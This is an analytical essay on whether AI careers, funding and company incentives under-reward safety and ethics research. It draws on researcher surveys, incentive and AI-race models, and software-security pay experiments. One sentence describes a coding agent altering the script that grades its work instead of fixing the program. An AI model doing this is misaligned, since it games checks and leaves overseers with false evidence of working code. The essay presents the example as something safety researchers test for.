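# Whether AI Careers, Funding and Hiring Under-Reward Safety and Ethics, and What Would Change the Incentives

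## What counts as a reward, and what under-rewarded would mean

People who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) earn publications, citations, grants, jobs, pay and promotion. A common complaint is that these rewards favour making AI systems faster and more capable over making them safe and fair. If so, able people have a reason to avoid work that prevents harm, even if they think it is important. The evidence is mixed. Safety papers draw more citations than the average AI paper and some safety posts pay very well, while studies of ethics staff inside companies describe small teams and little recognition. People disagree partly because those who make the complaint have different kinds of work in mind and mean different things by "under-rewarded".

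### Four kinds of work

Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, or to work faster or more cheaply. Typical projects are a new variant of gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a model's internal settings during training) or a model design that needs less training data. Safety research aims to prevent misuse, loss of human control, and misaligned behaviour, in which a system pursues something its makers did not intend. A safety researcher at a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models) might build a test that catches a coding agent altering the script that grades its work instead of fixing the faulty program.

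Ethics research studies the harms that AI causes to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions that nobody is accountable for. A university team might compare how often a hiring model rejects equally qualified men and women. Responsible-AI work puts these concerns into practice inside companies. People in these roles review products before launch, run fairness tests, write documentation and sometimes have to tell the product team to wait.

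Safety and ethics researchers mostly belong to separate communities. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces safety research to philosophers worried about superintelligent machines, and ethics research to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. In its network of authors, 83% of co-authorship ties linked people from the same community. A grant programme or job market that rewards one community may therefore do nothing for the other.

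Datasets use different boundaries. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, counts as safety research any work focused on making AI systems do their intended job in the real world with few harmful side effects. This includes work on undesired bias, which many people would file under ethics, and on robustness to noisy data. It excludes most privacy-preserving machine learning and all philosophical argument about what fairness is. ETO describes its definition as broad by design and its counts as estimates, so its growth rates and citation averages are weak evidence about work on loss of control in particular. Where the word "safety" brings in money or goodwill, people can also deliberately attach it to work that mainly advances capabilities or reputation, a practice critics call safetywashing.

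### What universities and companies pay in

A university career in AI depends on papers. The ones that count most appear at a few conferences, such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, where other researchers review the submissions and reject most of them. Citations, the references that later papers make to an earlier one, are a rough public measure of its influence. Hiring committees and grant-making agencies and foundations look at both. Grants pay for doctoral students and computing time, which produce further papers. In the United States and some other countries, the sequence leads to tenure, a permanent post that the university grants or refuses after several years. Since each reward helps to win the next, a researcher who chooses a topic with a slightly lower chance of acceptance can lose much more than one paper.

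An AI company pays its staff in salary and equity (shares or options whose value rises and falls with the company's). Promotion brings more of both, along with a say over what other people work on. Access to computing power is a less obvious reward. Experiments on large models need expensive chips, which companies ration among teams, so a researcher with a large allocation can run experiments that a colleague with a small one cannot. A safety team might earn excellent salaries and still lack the computing power to produce results that anyone notices.

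### Amount of work and reward per unit

Much of the argument rests on how little safety and ethics work there is. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, filtered them with keyword lists and then a language model, and kept 6,442 as safety or ethics research. That is about 6%, even though three of the twelve conferences specialise in these subjects. This share measures the amount of work, and a low amount does not imply a low reward per unit, meaning the citations, money or status that one paper, project or person earns.

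Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers, 60 of them on safety. The safety papers average 30 citations each and the other 940 average 20. Safety papers then receive 1,800 of the field's 20,600 citations, or about 9%. Someone could truthfully complain that safety gets less than a tenth of the field's citations, even though the average safety paper gets 50% more citations than the average paper on other topics.

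Safety work can make up a small share of papers or staff because demand is weak or because supply is scarce. If reviewers and employers care little for safety, few people will do it and they will earn poorly. If employers want it badly but few people have the training, the share will still be small but pay will be high. Safety work can also be both plentiful and badly paid, because people who want to do it for its own sake may accept a lower salary. Economists call the part of a pay gap that reflects a job's other attractions a compensating differential. Counting papers or staff is not enough to tell these situations apart.

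High average rewards do not settle the question either, because they cover only the people who found posts. A company could pay ten safety researchers well and turn away two hundred applicants. For a student choosing a specialty, the expected pay depends on both the salary and the chance of getting a post. If two specialties pay the same salary, but one hires one applicant in twenty and the other hires one in five, the first offers a quarter of the expected pay. The number of posts is a measure of amount, but it also affects the reward a newcomer can expect.

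### Three standards for "under-rewarded"

By what could be called the parity standard, safety or ethics work is under-rewarded if it earns less than equally good work elsewhere in AI. Testing this means comparing papers of similar quality at the same conferences, or people of similar skill and seniority in the same city. It is hard to judge which work is equally good. Citations are the usual measure of a paper's quality, but they are also one of the rewards in question, so adjusting for them assumes part of the answer. Blind ratings by reviewers would be better, provided the reviewers do not share the bias being investigated. A pay gap that remains after these adjustments may be a compensating differential, meaning that safety staff accept lower pay because part of their reward is doing work they believe in.

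The social-value standard compares the reward with what the work is worth to everyone. Nearly all research earns researchers less than it is worth to others, so the useful question is whether the shortfall is larger for safety and ethics than for capabilities. It may well be, since a method that prevents accidents benefits people who never pay for it. Economists call this an externality, meaning a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who decide. Capabilities research has external benefits too, and possibly external costs. To apply the standard, an analyst must estimate the harm at stake, how much the next piece of research would reduce it, and how much of that benefit goes to whoever did the work.

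For catastrophic risks, the first of those estimates is already very uncertain. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked researchers how likely it was that the long-run effect of machines outperforming people at every task would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. The median answer was 5% and the mean 9%. But the paper also cites an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. Multiplying such an unstable probability by the value of everything at risk can give almost any figure for the worth of safety research. Many of the harms that ethics research studies are easier to observe because they have already happened to identifiable people, though putting a price on them is still contentious.

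Under the stated-priority standard, work is under-rewarded if it gets less than AI researchers say it should. Surveys can measure this fairly cheaply. But researchers may be wrong about their field's priorities, and they are the people whom the present incentives attracted and kept.

The three standards need not agree. Imagine a safety project that is worth 100 units to society and earns its author 5, and an equally skilful capabilities project that is worth 20 and earns its author 4. The safety researcher is ahead by parity but badly under-rewarded by social value, receiving 5% of what the work is worth while the capabilities researcher receives 20%. People in the field, meanwhile, might think that enough researchers work on safety already. Which standard to use depends on who is asking. A student choosing a thesis topic will care about parity, and a government considering a subsidy should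 care about social value.

The answers may also differ between safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller describe a "distraction argument", common among ethics researchers, that concern with unlikely catastrophes draws talent, money and attention away from harms that marginalised groups already suffer. Someone who accepts this argument could think that ethics research is under-rewarded and safety research is over-rewarded.

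### What AI researchers say should have priority

The most direct evidence on stated priorities comes from a series of surveys led by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. The questionnaire defined safety research as AI research aimed primarily at minimising the potential risks of AI systems rather than improving their capabilities. Its examples included making models easier to interpret, formal verification, work on existential risk, and policy research on spreading AI's benefits. Respondents rated how much society should prioritise such research "relative to how much it is currently prioritized". According to the peer-reviewed account by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), 49% of 167 respondents chose "more" or "much more" in 2016, compared with 68% of 263 in 2022 and 70% of 1,329 in 2023. The increase from 2016 to 2022 is far too large to be sampling error, but the increase from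 2022 to 2023 is well within it. The answers are also relative to different baselines, because each group was judging against how much society prioritised safety research at the time.

The 2023 round surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and about half of them saw this question. Only 15% of the people contacted took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported suspicions that the survey's backers had influenced its questions on extinction. The suspicions arose because AI Impacts has taken money from funders in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in existential risk. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that the subject deserved at least one survey. The funding is worth knowing about, but it may not explain the 70%. The organisers paid participants and gave few hints of the contents beforehand,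 and only about one respondent in ten reported having thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human AI.

The wording is a bigger problem. The question mentions no trade-off, and it is easy to want more of a good thing when you don't have to give anything up for it. Respondents were less enthusiastic when the same survey asked for a comparison. It described computer scientist Stuart Russell's worry that an advanced AI will give you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Of the respondents, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. Yet they did not in general rate it as more valuable to work on today than other problems. They could still consistently want more safety research, since a problem may be no more valuable than others and still get too little effort, and Russell's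 problem is only one part of safety research. But these results don't show that the profession wants safety put first. Respondents were also split on the pace of AI progress over the next five years, with 35% preferring slower progress and 38% preferring faster.

The figure is also weak evidence about ethics research. In 2023, half the respondents saw an extra example, on measuring and reducing bias in AI models, and the answers did not change. This could equally mean that researchers value safety and ethics research alike or that they paid little attention to the examples.

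*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey, which contacted almost 100,000 researchers who had published AI papers in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. O'Donovan and colleagues object to the AI Impacts approach of treating researchers as forecasters, and asked instead, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" About 3% named existential risk and 4% alignment and control. Another 11% named malicious use, 9% misinformation, and roughly 4% each bias and privacy, with women twice as likely as men to name bias. The low figures for existential risk and alignment do not contradict the 70%, because the question allowed only one answer, and a researcher whose first thought was misinformation may still want far more work on control. They do suggest that many of those who want more "safety research" are thinking of everyday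 harms. The survey also found that two thirds of respondents would hold the creators of AI systems responsible for their real-world impacts, and that a majority thought the technology industry had too big a role in setting research priorities. In a smaller poll that the paper cites, 77% of 475 respondents, all members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of directly pursuing artificial general intelligence.

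The 2023 answers to the AI Impacts question appear to be the latest published, although Grace wrote in July 2025, in reply to AlexChalk (2025), *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, that results from a 2024 round "should be out soon". Newer evidence concerns risk and speed. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That is well above the 35% of 2023, but the questions differ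 too much to show a trend.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatures show that many employees hold this view, but not what share of the workforce does. Someone can also want a slower race without wanting safety colleagues to earn more or get promoted sooner, and none of these surveys asked about pay or promotion for safety staff.

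In universities, at least, the people who answer such surveys also hand out many of the rewards, since they review papers, choose what to cite and sit on hiring committees. An earlier report on the 2024 survey, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), found that AI researchers want the technology to reflect human values but take little notice of social science research. Where that is so, they may sympathise with ethics researchers in neighbouring disciplines but not cite their work.

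## Why competition can pay for speed and not for safety

A profession can want safety to have more priority and still not reward it. People in a competition respond to what it rewards, and a competition can reward speed but not caution even when nobody in it is reckless or dishonest. Economists and researchers who study science have described several ways this happens.

### Harm that falls on other people

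Suppose a developer has finished training a model and could spend another three months testing it. The tests would prevent a 1% chance of damage worth 10,000, which is an expected harm of 100. Launching now would earn the developer 30 more. If the damage happens, the developer bears 10% of it in lost customers, repairs and legal claims, and other people bear the rest. Waiting therefore saves the developer an expected 10 and costs it 30, so it launches. When everyone's losses are counted, waiting would have produced a net gain of 70. The developer waits only if its own share of the avoided harm exceeds its gain from speed, which here means bearing more than 30% of the damage.

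The example leaves out what users lose while they wait for a useful product. If they lost 80 from the delay, the total loss would be 110, and launching immediately would be right for society too. The example also counts the developer's 30 as new wealth, when most of it may be business taken from a rival. In that case, each company would lose little if both had to delay. A company can therefore sincerely support a rule for the whole industry and still refuse to slow down alone.

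If externalities drive the problem, we would expect developers to work harder to prevent failures that hurt their own customers than those that hurt other people, and to test for longer when the law makes them pay a larger share of the damage. We would also expect too little safety work, and rewards for it that fall short of its social value. But safety researchers would not necessarily earn less than equally able colleagues, because a company that undervalues safety must still pay the going rate to fill the few safety posts it opens.

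### Paying for what is easy to measure

People with other duties do much of the work that makes a system safe. An engineer, for example, has to ship a feature and also check how it can fail. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) argue in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* that a bonus for one task draws effort away from the others, which economists call the multitask problem. They use it to explain why employers often pay people with several duties a fixed wage, even when good measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to bonuses.

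A small version of the model has two tasks. Let s be the worker's effort on speed and q the effort on safety. The employer pays b_s for each unit of s and b_q for each unit of q. Effort costs the worker ½(s² + q² + 2γsq), where γ measures how far the two tasks compete for the same time and attention. At γ = 0, work on one does not make the other any harder. The worker increases each kind of effort until the next unit costs as much as it pays, which gives two conditions:

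b_s = s + γq

b_q = q + γs

Solving them gives q = (b_q − γb_s)/(1 − γ²). The pay rate for speed, b_s, enters with a minus sign, so raising it lowers effort on safety whenever γ is positive.

With γ = 0.5, b_q = 0.6 and b_s = 1, the worker puts 0.93 units of effort into speed and 0.13 into safety. If the employer raises b_s to 1.2, effort on speed rises to 1.2 and effort on safety falls to zero. The employer still offers 0.6 a unit for safety, but an hour spent on safety now costs the worker too much in lost speed pay.

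The formula also shows two ways to raise q again. Lowering b_s to 0.8 raises q to 0.27, and raising b_q to 0.8 with b_s at 1 raises q to 0.40. The second raises q more but is harder to do, because safety is harder to measure than speed. Anyone can see a release date or a benchmark score, but successful safety work results in an accident that does not happen, and perhaps would not have happened anyway. A bonus tied to such a noisy measure makes pay depend on luck, and workers who dislike risk will want compensation for that. Workers can also game a poor measure. Someone paid by the number of faults reported, for example, might file a hundred trivial ones. Better tests of safety would reduce both problems and let employers raise b_q. Where no good test exists, a weaker reward for speed may be the only way to protect safety work.

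Employers can also give the tasks to different people. In a later model, Balmaceda (2011, *Job Design and Incentives*) found that firms narrow jobs to stop workers from neglecting the badly rewarded parts. A separate safety team follows this logic, since its members get no launch bonus. But such a team usually needs time and information from the product's engineers, whose rewards have not changed.

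The multitask problem implies something more specific than the externality does. Stronger rewards for speed should lead the same people to put less effort into safety, even if the reward for safety doesn't change, and the loss should be smallest where safety is easy to measure. Researchers can test this with experiments on software security, because they can vary what they ask programmers for and then inspect the code.

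### Races to publish first

Academics rarely receive a bonus for speed, but the first team to publish a result gets most of the credit. It is hard to show from citations that racing to publish first lowers quality, because citations also depend on how important the topic is. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) avoids this problem by studying structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores every structure on how well it fits the experimental data. The scores reflect how well the team did the work, regardless of how important the protein is.

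Hill and Stein studied 20,434 protein structures, each the first of its kind in the archive. They measured each project's potential by predicting how heavily other researchers would cite the result, based on facts known before the project began, such as the type of protein, the organism and the number of earlier papers about the protein. Projects at the 90th percentile of potential were 3.8 percentage points more likely to involve a race between teams than projects at the 10th, from a base of about 6%. Teams finished the high-potential projects roughly two and a half months sooner than the low-potential ones, which typically took 1.8 years, but the resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

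Controlling for the size and complexity of the molecule reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth, so the gap doesn't seem to arise mainly because important proteins are harder to solve. Comparing projects led by the same scientist left a gap of about half a standard deviation, although the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant. Hill and Stein also found that quality fell less as potential rose among structural-genomics groups, which governments fund to map a wide variety of proteins. These groups have less reason to race because they publish only about 20% of their structures in journals, compared with more than 80% for other scientists. In a survey experiment that varied how much competition scientists believed a project faced, those who believed it was very competitive chose to work faster and do fewer quality checks. Together these tests are strong evidence that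 competition causes much of the loss in quality.

Later teams recovered most of the lost quality, but usually by running a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that this repair work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The rush is surprising because losing a race does limited harm. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023), a companion study of the same archive, found that winners get more attention but that the losing team is only 2.6% less likely to publish.

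Smaldino and McElreath (2016) argue in *The natural selection of bad science* that careless methods can also spread without anyone choosing to rush, cheat or loaf, as long as publications weigh heavily in careers. They simulated a population of laboratories that differ in how much effort they put into each study. More effort means fewer false positives (reports of an effect where there is none), but also fewer studies. Laboratories with more publications are more likely to produce new laboratories that copy their methods. Over many generations, effort falls to its minimum and false positives become common. Repeating other laboratories' studies does not stop the decline, even with a heavy penalty for results that fail to replicate, because careless laboratories that escape detection still publish the most.

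This result comes from a simulation and depends on the assumption that publication counts decide who succeeds. Hiring committees that read candidates' papers closely would weaken the effect. Still, the model is one explanation of how a profession can sincerely favour careful work and do less of it over time. Opinions such as those in the AI Impacts surveys would not prevent the decline, because the people who act on them would train fewer successors.

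Both studies concern careful and careless work on any topic and do not compare safety research with capabilities research, so a safety paper on a fashionable problem faces the same pressure toward carelessness as a paper on a new model design. Applied to AI, their findings imply that the most crowded topics will have the weakest checks, that slow projects will lose out to quick ones, and that groups with less need to publish will do more careful work. The findings are relevant to the rewards for safety mainly where safety projects take longer than the alternatives, or where the checks that authors skip are safety checks.

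### Models of AI developers racing

Several researchers have built models that combine the prize for being first with the harm to others. The simplest is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), where n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

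Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and one team considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en). If that figure exceeds 1, the team chooses full safety.

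With μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, s falls to 0.2 and the chance rises to 80%. Halving the enmity lowers the chance to 60% for five teams and to zero for two. A larger μ also helps, because teams gain less by cutting corners when skill matters more. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. If two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1 can see each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because the leader has more reason to take risks when the race is close.

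These results rest on strong assumptions: there is one prize, precautions only slow a team down, and no customer prefers the safer product. Models from 2026 relax some of these assumptions. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and having more firms in the market shifts the industry's resources towards speed. Above a certain number of firms, they race even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

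Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much impatience, disregard for the danger to others and competition for a prize each contribute to the speed of AI development. In the model, three laboratories decide how much of their growing computing power to put into capabilities research, while safety research gets a fixed 5%. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three, and arriving earlier improves a laboratory's odds of winning a commercial prize. Each laboratory counts only a third of the danger it adds. It will accept another month of delay only if this lowers the cumulative hazard, a running total of monthly risk, by about 0.083. Under a rule binding all three, a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough to justify the month. Impatience accounts for 0.0025 of the 0.083, the uncounted danger to the other laboratories for 0.005,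 and the contest for the prize for 0.075.

In Gan's main scenario, racing laboratories get from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The common rule stretches this to 69 months and cuts the chance to 6%. The 18 months and the 75% are inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would choose that speed. The figures are therefore not forecasts. The more useful result is that the contest and the externality multiply each other's effects, so removing either one lowers the risk considerably. Removing the contest alone lowers it to 12%, and removing the externality alone lowers it to 33%. This matters for policy because liability law acts on the externality and leaves the commercial prize in place.

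*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a competition that does not always become a race. Two firms adjust their speed continuously while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of that knowledge, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, the leader pauses until safety knowledge or its rival catches up, only to protect its own profits. At intermediate risk, either pattern can persist, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Because the firms ignore harm to everyone else, they could keep racing at a risk that is far too high for the public.

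Fudenberg and Koh also found that secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm with hidden capabilities can build a lead before its rival reacts. This seems to contradict the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that ignorance is safer, but the two models differ in timing. Teams in the 2013 model choose only once, so knowing about a rival can only change how much risk they take. In the 2026 model, firms can respond when they see a rival speed up, so speeding up openly has consequences. Real developers are closer to the 2026 model, because they release new models every few months and watch one another closely.

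The models also differ on whether one cautious company would change how the others behave. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors expect competitors to slow down if a firm can convincingly commit to safety. In Gan's main scenario, a small act of restraint has no effect on rivals, and a large one slows them only partly. The outcome depends on how large the prize is compared with what each company keeps if it loses, which nobody has measured for AI.

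Some evidence on behaviour comes from a game in which each player chooses Safe or Unsafe every round. Safe moves their company forward by 1 and costs money, while Unsafe moves it forward by 1.5 and raises the chance of losing everything at the end. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), the game lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each one, and the leader takes the prize. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that human players responded to their opponent's last move and chose Unsafe more often when they were behind. The key findings were exploratory, and players in a short game have much less at stake than a company. Still, the findings suggest testing whether developers cut safety work when a competitor overtakes them.

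### What pulls the other way

Companies can lose customers and staff over an accident. If the developer in the first example expected to lose another 25 from damage to its reputation, waiting would save it 35 instead of 10, so it would delay the launch. Reputation has this effect only if outsiders can trace the harm to the company, which is easier when a chatbot insults a customer than when online fraud gradually rises.

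Competition can favour safety when faults harm the buyer. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a provider that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. Each accident costs the agency that uses the chatbot. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and wins business from its rivals, so the agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. Competition for business speeds up the laboratories in Gan's model, but here it makes firms more careful. The provider may still invest too little, because its fees return only part of the benefit that safer training brings to every agency. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors but not catastrophes, so it supports optimism about reliable products but gives little guidance on loss of control.

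The main private restraint on a developer risking catastrophe is that it would suffer too. Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish competitor. This fits the high-risk case in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but self-interest restrains only developers who believe the risk is high, so when competitors disagree about the danger, the least worried may set the pace.

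People also do safety work because they care about it. In the multitask model, such a worker behaves as though b_q were higher. If concern for safety is worth 0.3 a unit on top of the 0.6 in pay, the worker puts 0.4 into safety even when the speed bonus is 1.2, while an indifferent colleague puts in nothing. Balmaceda found that firms have less need to narrow jobs when workers hold moral standards of this kind. But an employer can take advantage of the motive by paying less, and the selection process that Smaldino and McElreath describe would still work against a researcher who publishes fewer papers for reasons of conscience.

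Incentives change most when safety work also improves the product. In the two-task formula, γ becomes negative because effort on one task makes the other easier. With γ = −0.5 and b_q still at 0.6, raising b_s from 1 to 1.2 lifts effort on safety from 1.47 to 1.60. For example, training a model on human feedback reduces toxic answers and also makes the model follow instructions better. Safety work without this benefit has to compete for resources. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, points out that computing power spent on safety research neither serves customers nor advances the frontier, though some legitimate safety research does advance capabilities. Companies will therefore probably reward safety work most when it is close to the product, and least when only outsiders would benefit. They may also reward work that brings dangerous capabilities sooner,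 which is why critics worry about safetywashing.

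## What software security shows about paying for speed

Models of AI developers racing each other are hard to check because the disasters they describe have not happened. Software security has decades of failures to study. Researchers have worked out some of the reasons companies sold insecure programs, given programmers realistic tasks to see what they would do, and tried paying them differently.

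### Why insecure software sold

*Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) argued that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. One example was cash machine fraud. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, whereas in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless, and epidemics of fraud followed. American banks suffered much less fraud while spending less on security, because they spent the money more effectively. The countries differ in other ways too, but this pattern is what we would expect if companies work hardest to prevent the losses they pay for themselves. It also shows that the size of a security budget can be a poor measure of security.

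Software sellers, whose licences usually disclaim liability, were in much the same position as the British banks. Their customers had little reason to protect strangers either. Anderson observed that someone who would happily pay $100 to protect their own computer would be unlikely to pay even $1 to stop criminals using it to attack Amazon.

Software companies profited from releasing products early because their markets tended to have one big winner. Other companies write add-ons for a program with many users, and those add-ons attract more users. Extra copies cost almost nothing to make, and customers find it expensive to switch. A company that arrived early could therefore keep its lead for years, even with a worse product. Anderson described the resulting attitude as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", and considered it perfectly rational in such a market. Strict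 security could even reduce sales, because it made work harder for the outside developers whose programs drew in users.

Buyers might have changed this by paying more for secure programs, but they couldn't tell which ones were secure. Anderson explained the consequence with George Akerlof's model of the used-car market. Suppose there are 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, or "lemons", worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. A buyer who thinks either kind is equally likely will offer $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only lemons remain, and the price drops to $1,000.

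The collapse is not inevitable. If buyers valued a good car at $4,000 and its owner would accept $3,000, buyers would offer at least $3,000 if at least two thirds of the cars were good. But where buyers expect most products to be poor, a company that spends more on quality cannot recover the cost. Unlike someone selling a used car, a software company often doesn't know how many flaws its product has, and it has little reason to find out if it earns nothing extra for security.

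Independent testing is the obvious remedy. Under the Orange Book, a US standard, the government evaluated products that it planned to rely on. Later European and international schemes had vendors choose and pay their evaluators, which gave them a reason to look for the most lenient one. Anderson had worked on about half a dozen disputes over such evaluations and found the results unsatisfactory in every case. Disputed cases are not a fair sample, but the conflict of interest is clear. *Security Economics*, his 2012 retrospective, reports that work of this kind later influenced European Union policy.

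### What programmers do when nobody asks for security

Anderson wrote about companies, but individual programmers also decide how much care to take. A series of experiments tested this with a small job, storing users' passwords. A careful programmer stores a scrambled version of each password (a hash) that is hard to reverse, so a thief who copies the database cannot simply read the passwords.

In the first experiments, 40 computer science students built the registration page for a university social network. Half of them received instructions that mentioned security. According to *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies*, 14 of these 20 students attempted a secure solution, compared with only 2 of the other 20. Many of those who failed said they would have done better for a real employer.

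Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019), in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, tested that excuse. They posed as a start-up that had just lost its developer and hired 43 freelancers online. They left one freelancer out of the statistics for suspecting that the job was a study. Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues (2020), in *Replication*, ran a similar experiment with freelancers who knew it was research. The table shows how many participants stored passwords securely, counting only first submissions for the freelancers who thought the job was real.

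| Participants | Not asked for security | Asked for security |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Freelancers who thought the job was real | 4 of 21 | 13 of 21 |
| Freelancers who knew it was a study | 5 of 21 | 15 of 22 |

Asking for security made a large difference each time, and people were not much more careful in real work than in a study. Still, more than a third of the freelancers with a real job failed even when the client asked for security. The standard for "secure" was also lenient, since five of the 13 successes used MD5, an outdated method that attackers can defeat quickly. Eight freelancers at some point used Base64, a way of rewriting text that anyone can reverse. *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021) describes a related experiment in which developers first had to write a specification. This improved security only slightly, and many who stored passwords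 badly were confident that they knew how to store them properly.

Naiakshina and colleagues also varied the pay, offering some freelancers €100 and others €200. In the €200 group, 11 of 22 submitted a secure solution the first time, compared with 6 of 20 in the €100 group. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.22), but a study this small would usually miss an effect of that size. The extra €100 was for the whole job, not specifically for security, so the multitask model does not predict that it would shift effort from one part of the job to another.

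Pay had a clearer effect on who took the work. When the advertisement asked for security, 11 of 31 freelancers accepted at €100 and 14 of 20 at €200. When it did not, most accepted at either price. One freelancer who was asked to add security afterwards wanted another €20. Programmers evidently saw security as extra work and wanted more money for it, so a client who neither asked nor paid for it usually did not get it.

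### A bonus for fewer warnings

*Security Incentivization* (Rass, Pinzger and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a reward for security itself. In 14 teams, 84 students at the University of Klagenfurt in Austria spent a semester building multiplayer games, each with an Android app and a server program. Students could earn up to 20 bonus points on top of the usual 200, enough to raise their final mark by a full grade. For eight teams, the bonus depended on three automatic scanners that flag possibly insecure code. For the other six, it depended on a tool that checks general code quality. Both groups received both sets of results, so only the reward differed.

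The scanners' warnings per line of code gave each team a density, Q. In each of the last two of the course's three work periods, a team in the security group could earn

bonus = 10 × (1 − Q_new / Q_old)

points, with no penalty if the density rose. A team that reduced its density from 0.10 to 0.04 would earn 6 points.

The median was 5 warnings per 100 lines in the security group and 8 in the control group. The regression estimate (β = −0.396, p = 0.034) corresponds to averages of about 6.8 and 9.8 warnings per 100 lines, a 30% reduction.

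The bonus may not have caused that difference. The security group was already ahead in the first work period, when nobody could earn a bonus. The published regression coefficients imply that its server programs then had 69% fewer warnings than the control group's. By the end of the course, the gap had grown only slightly, to 73%. Students knew a bonus was coming, which might have made them careful from the start. But the bonus rewarded improvement, so a team trying to maximize it had a reason to start badly.

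The groups also differed in other ways, because Rass and colleagues assigned whole course sections to each condition and only one of the four instructors taught in both. Once they controlled for the work period and for whether the program was an app or a server, the groups' densities no longer differed significantly. The change in density from one period to the next, which the bonus rewarded, did not differ significantly either. Rass and colleagues treat the security group's higher average ratio for server programs (4.91 against 2.73) as greater improvement, but under their own formula any ratio above 1 means that the density rose. The experiment is encouraging about the method, but it is weak evidence that the reward, which was marks rather than money, made the code safer.

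Teams could also game a reward based on scanners by planting flaws early and earning points for removing them later. Rass and colleagues saw no obvious sign of this in the record of code changes, though they admit that subtle cases would be hard to spot. Teams could also pad their code, since harmless extra lines lower the density of warnings without removing any flaws. In the last period, the security group's apps had about 38% more warnings than the control group's but 79% more code, so a manager comparing densities would have ranked them as safer despite the extra warnings. The security teams had more members on average, which may explain the longer programs without any cheating.

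Even an honest count of warnings can be misleading, because scanners raise false alarms and miss real flaws, and this measure gave trivial and critical warnings the same weight. A team could clear fifty trivial warnings and still leave a broken login check that none of the scanners detected.

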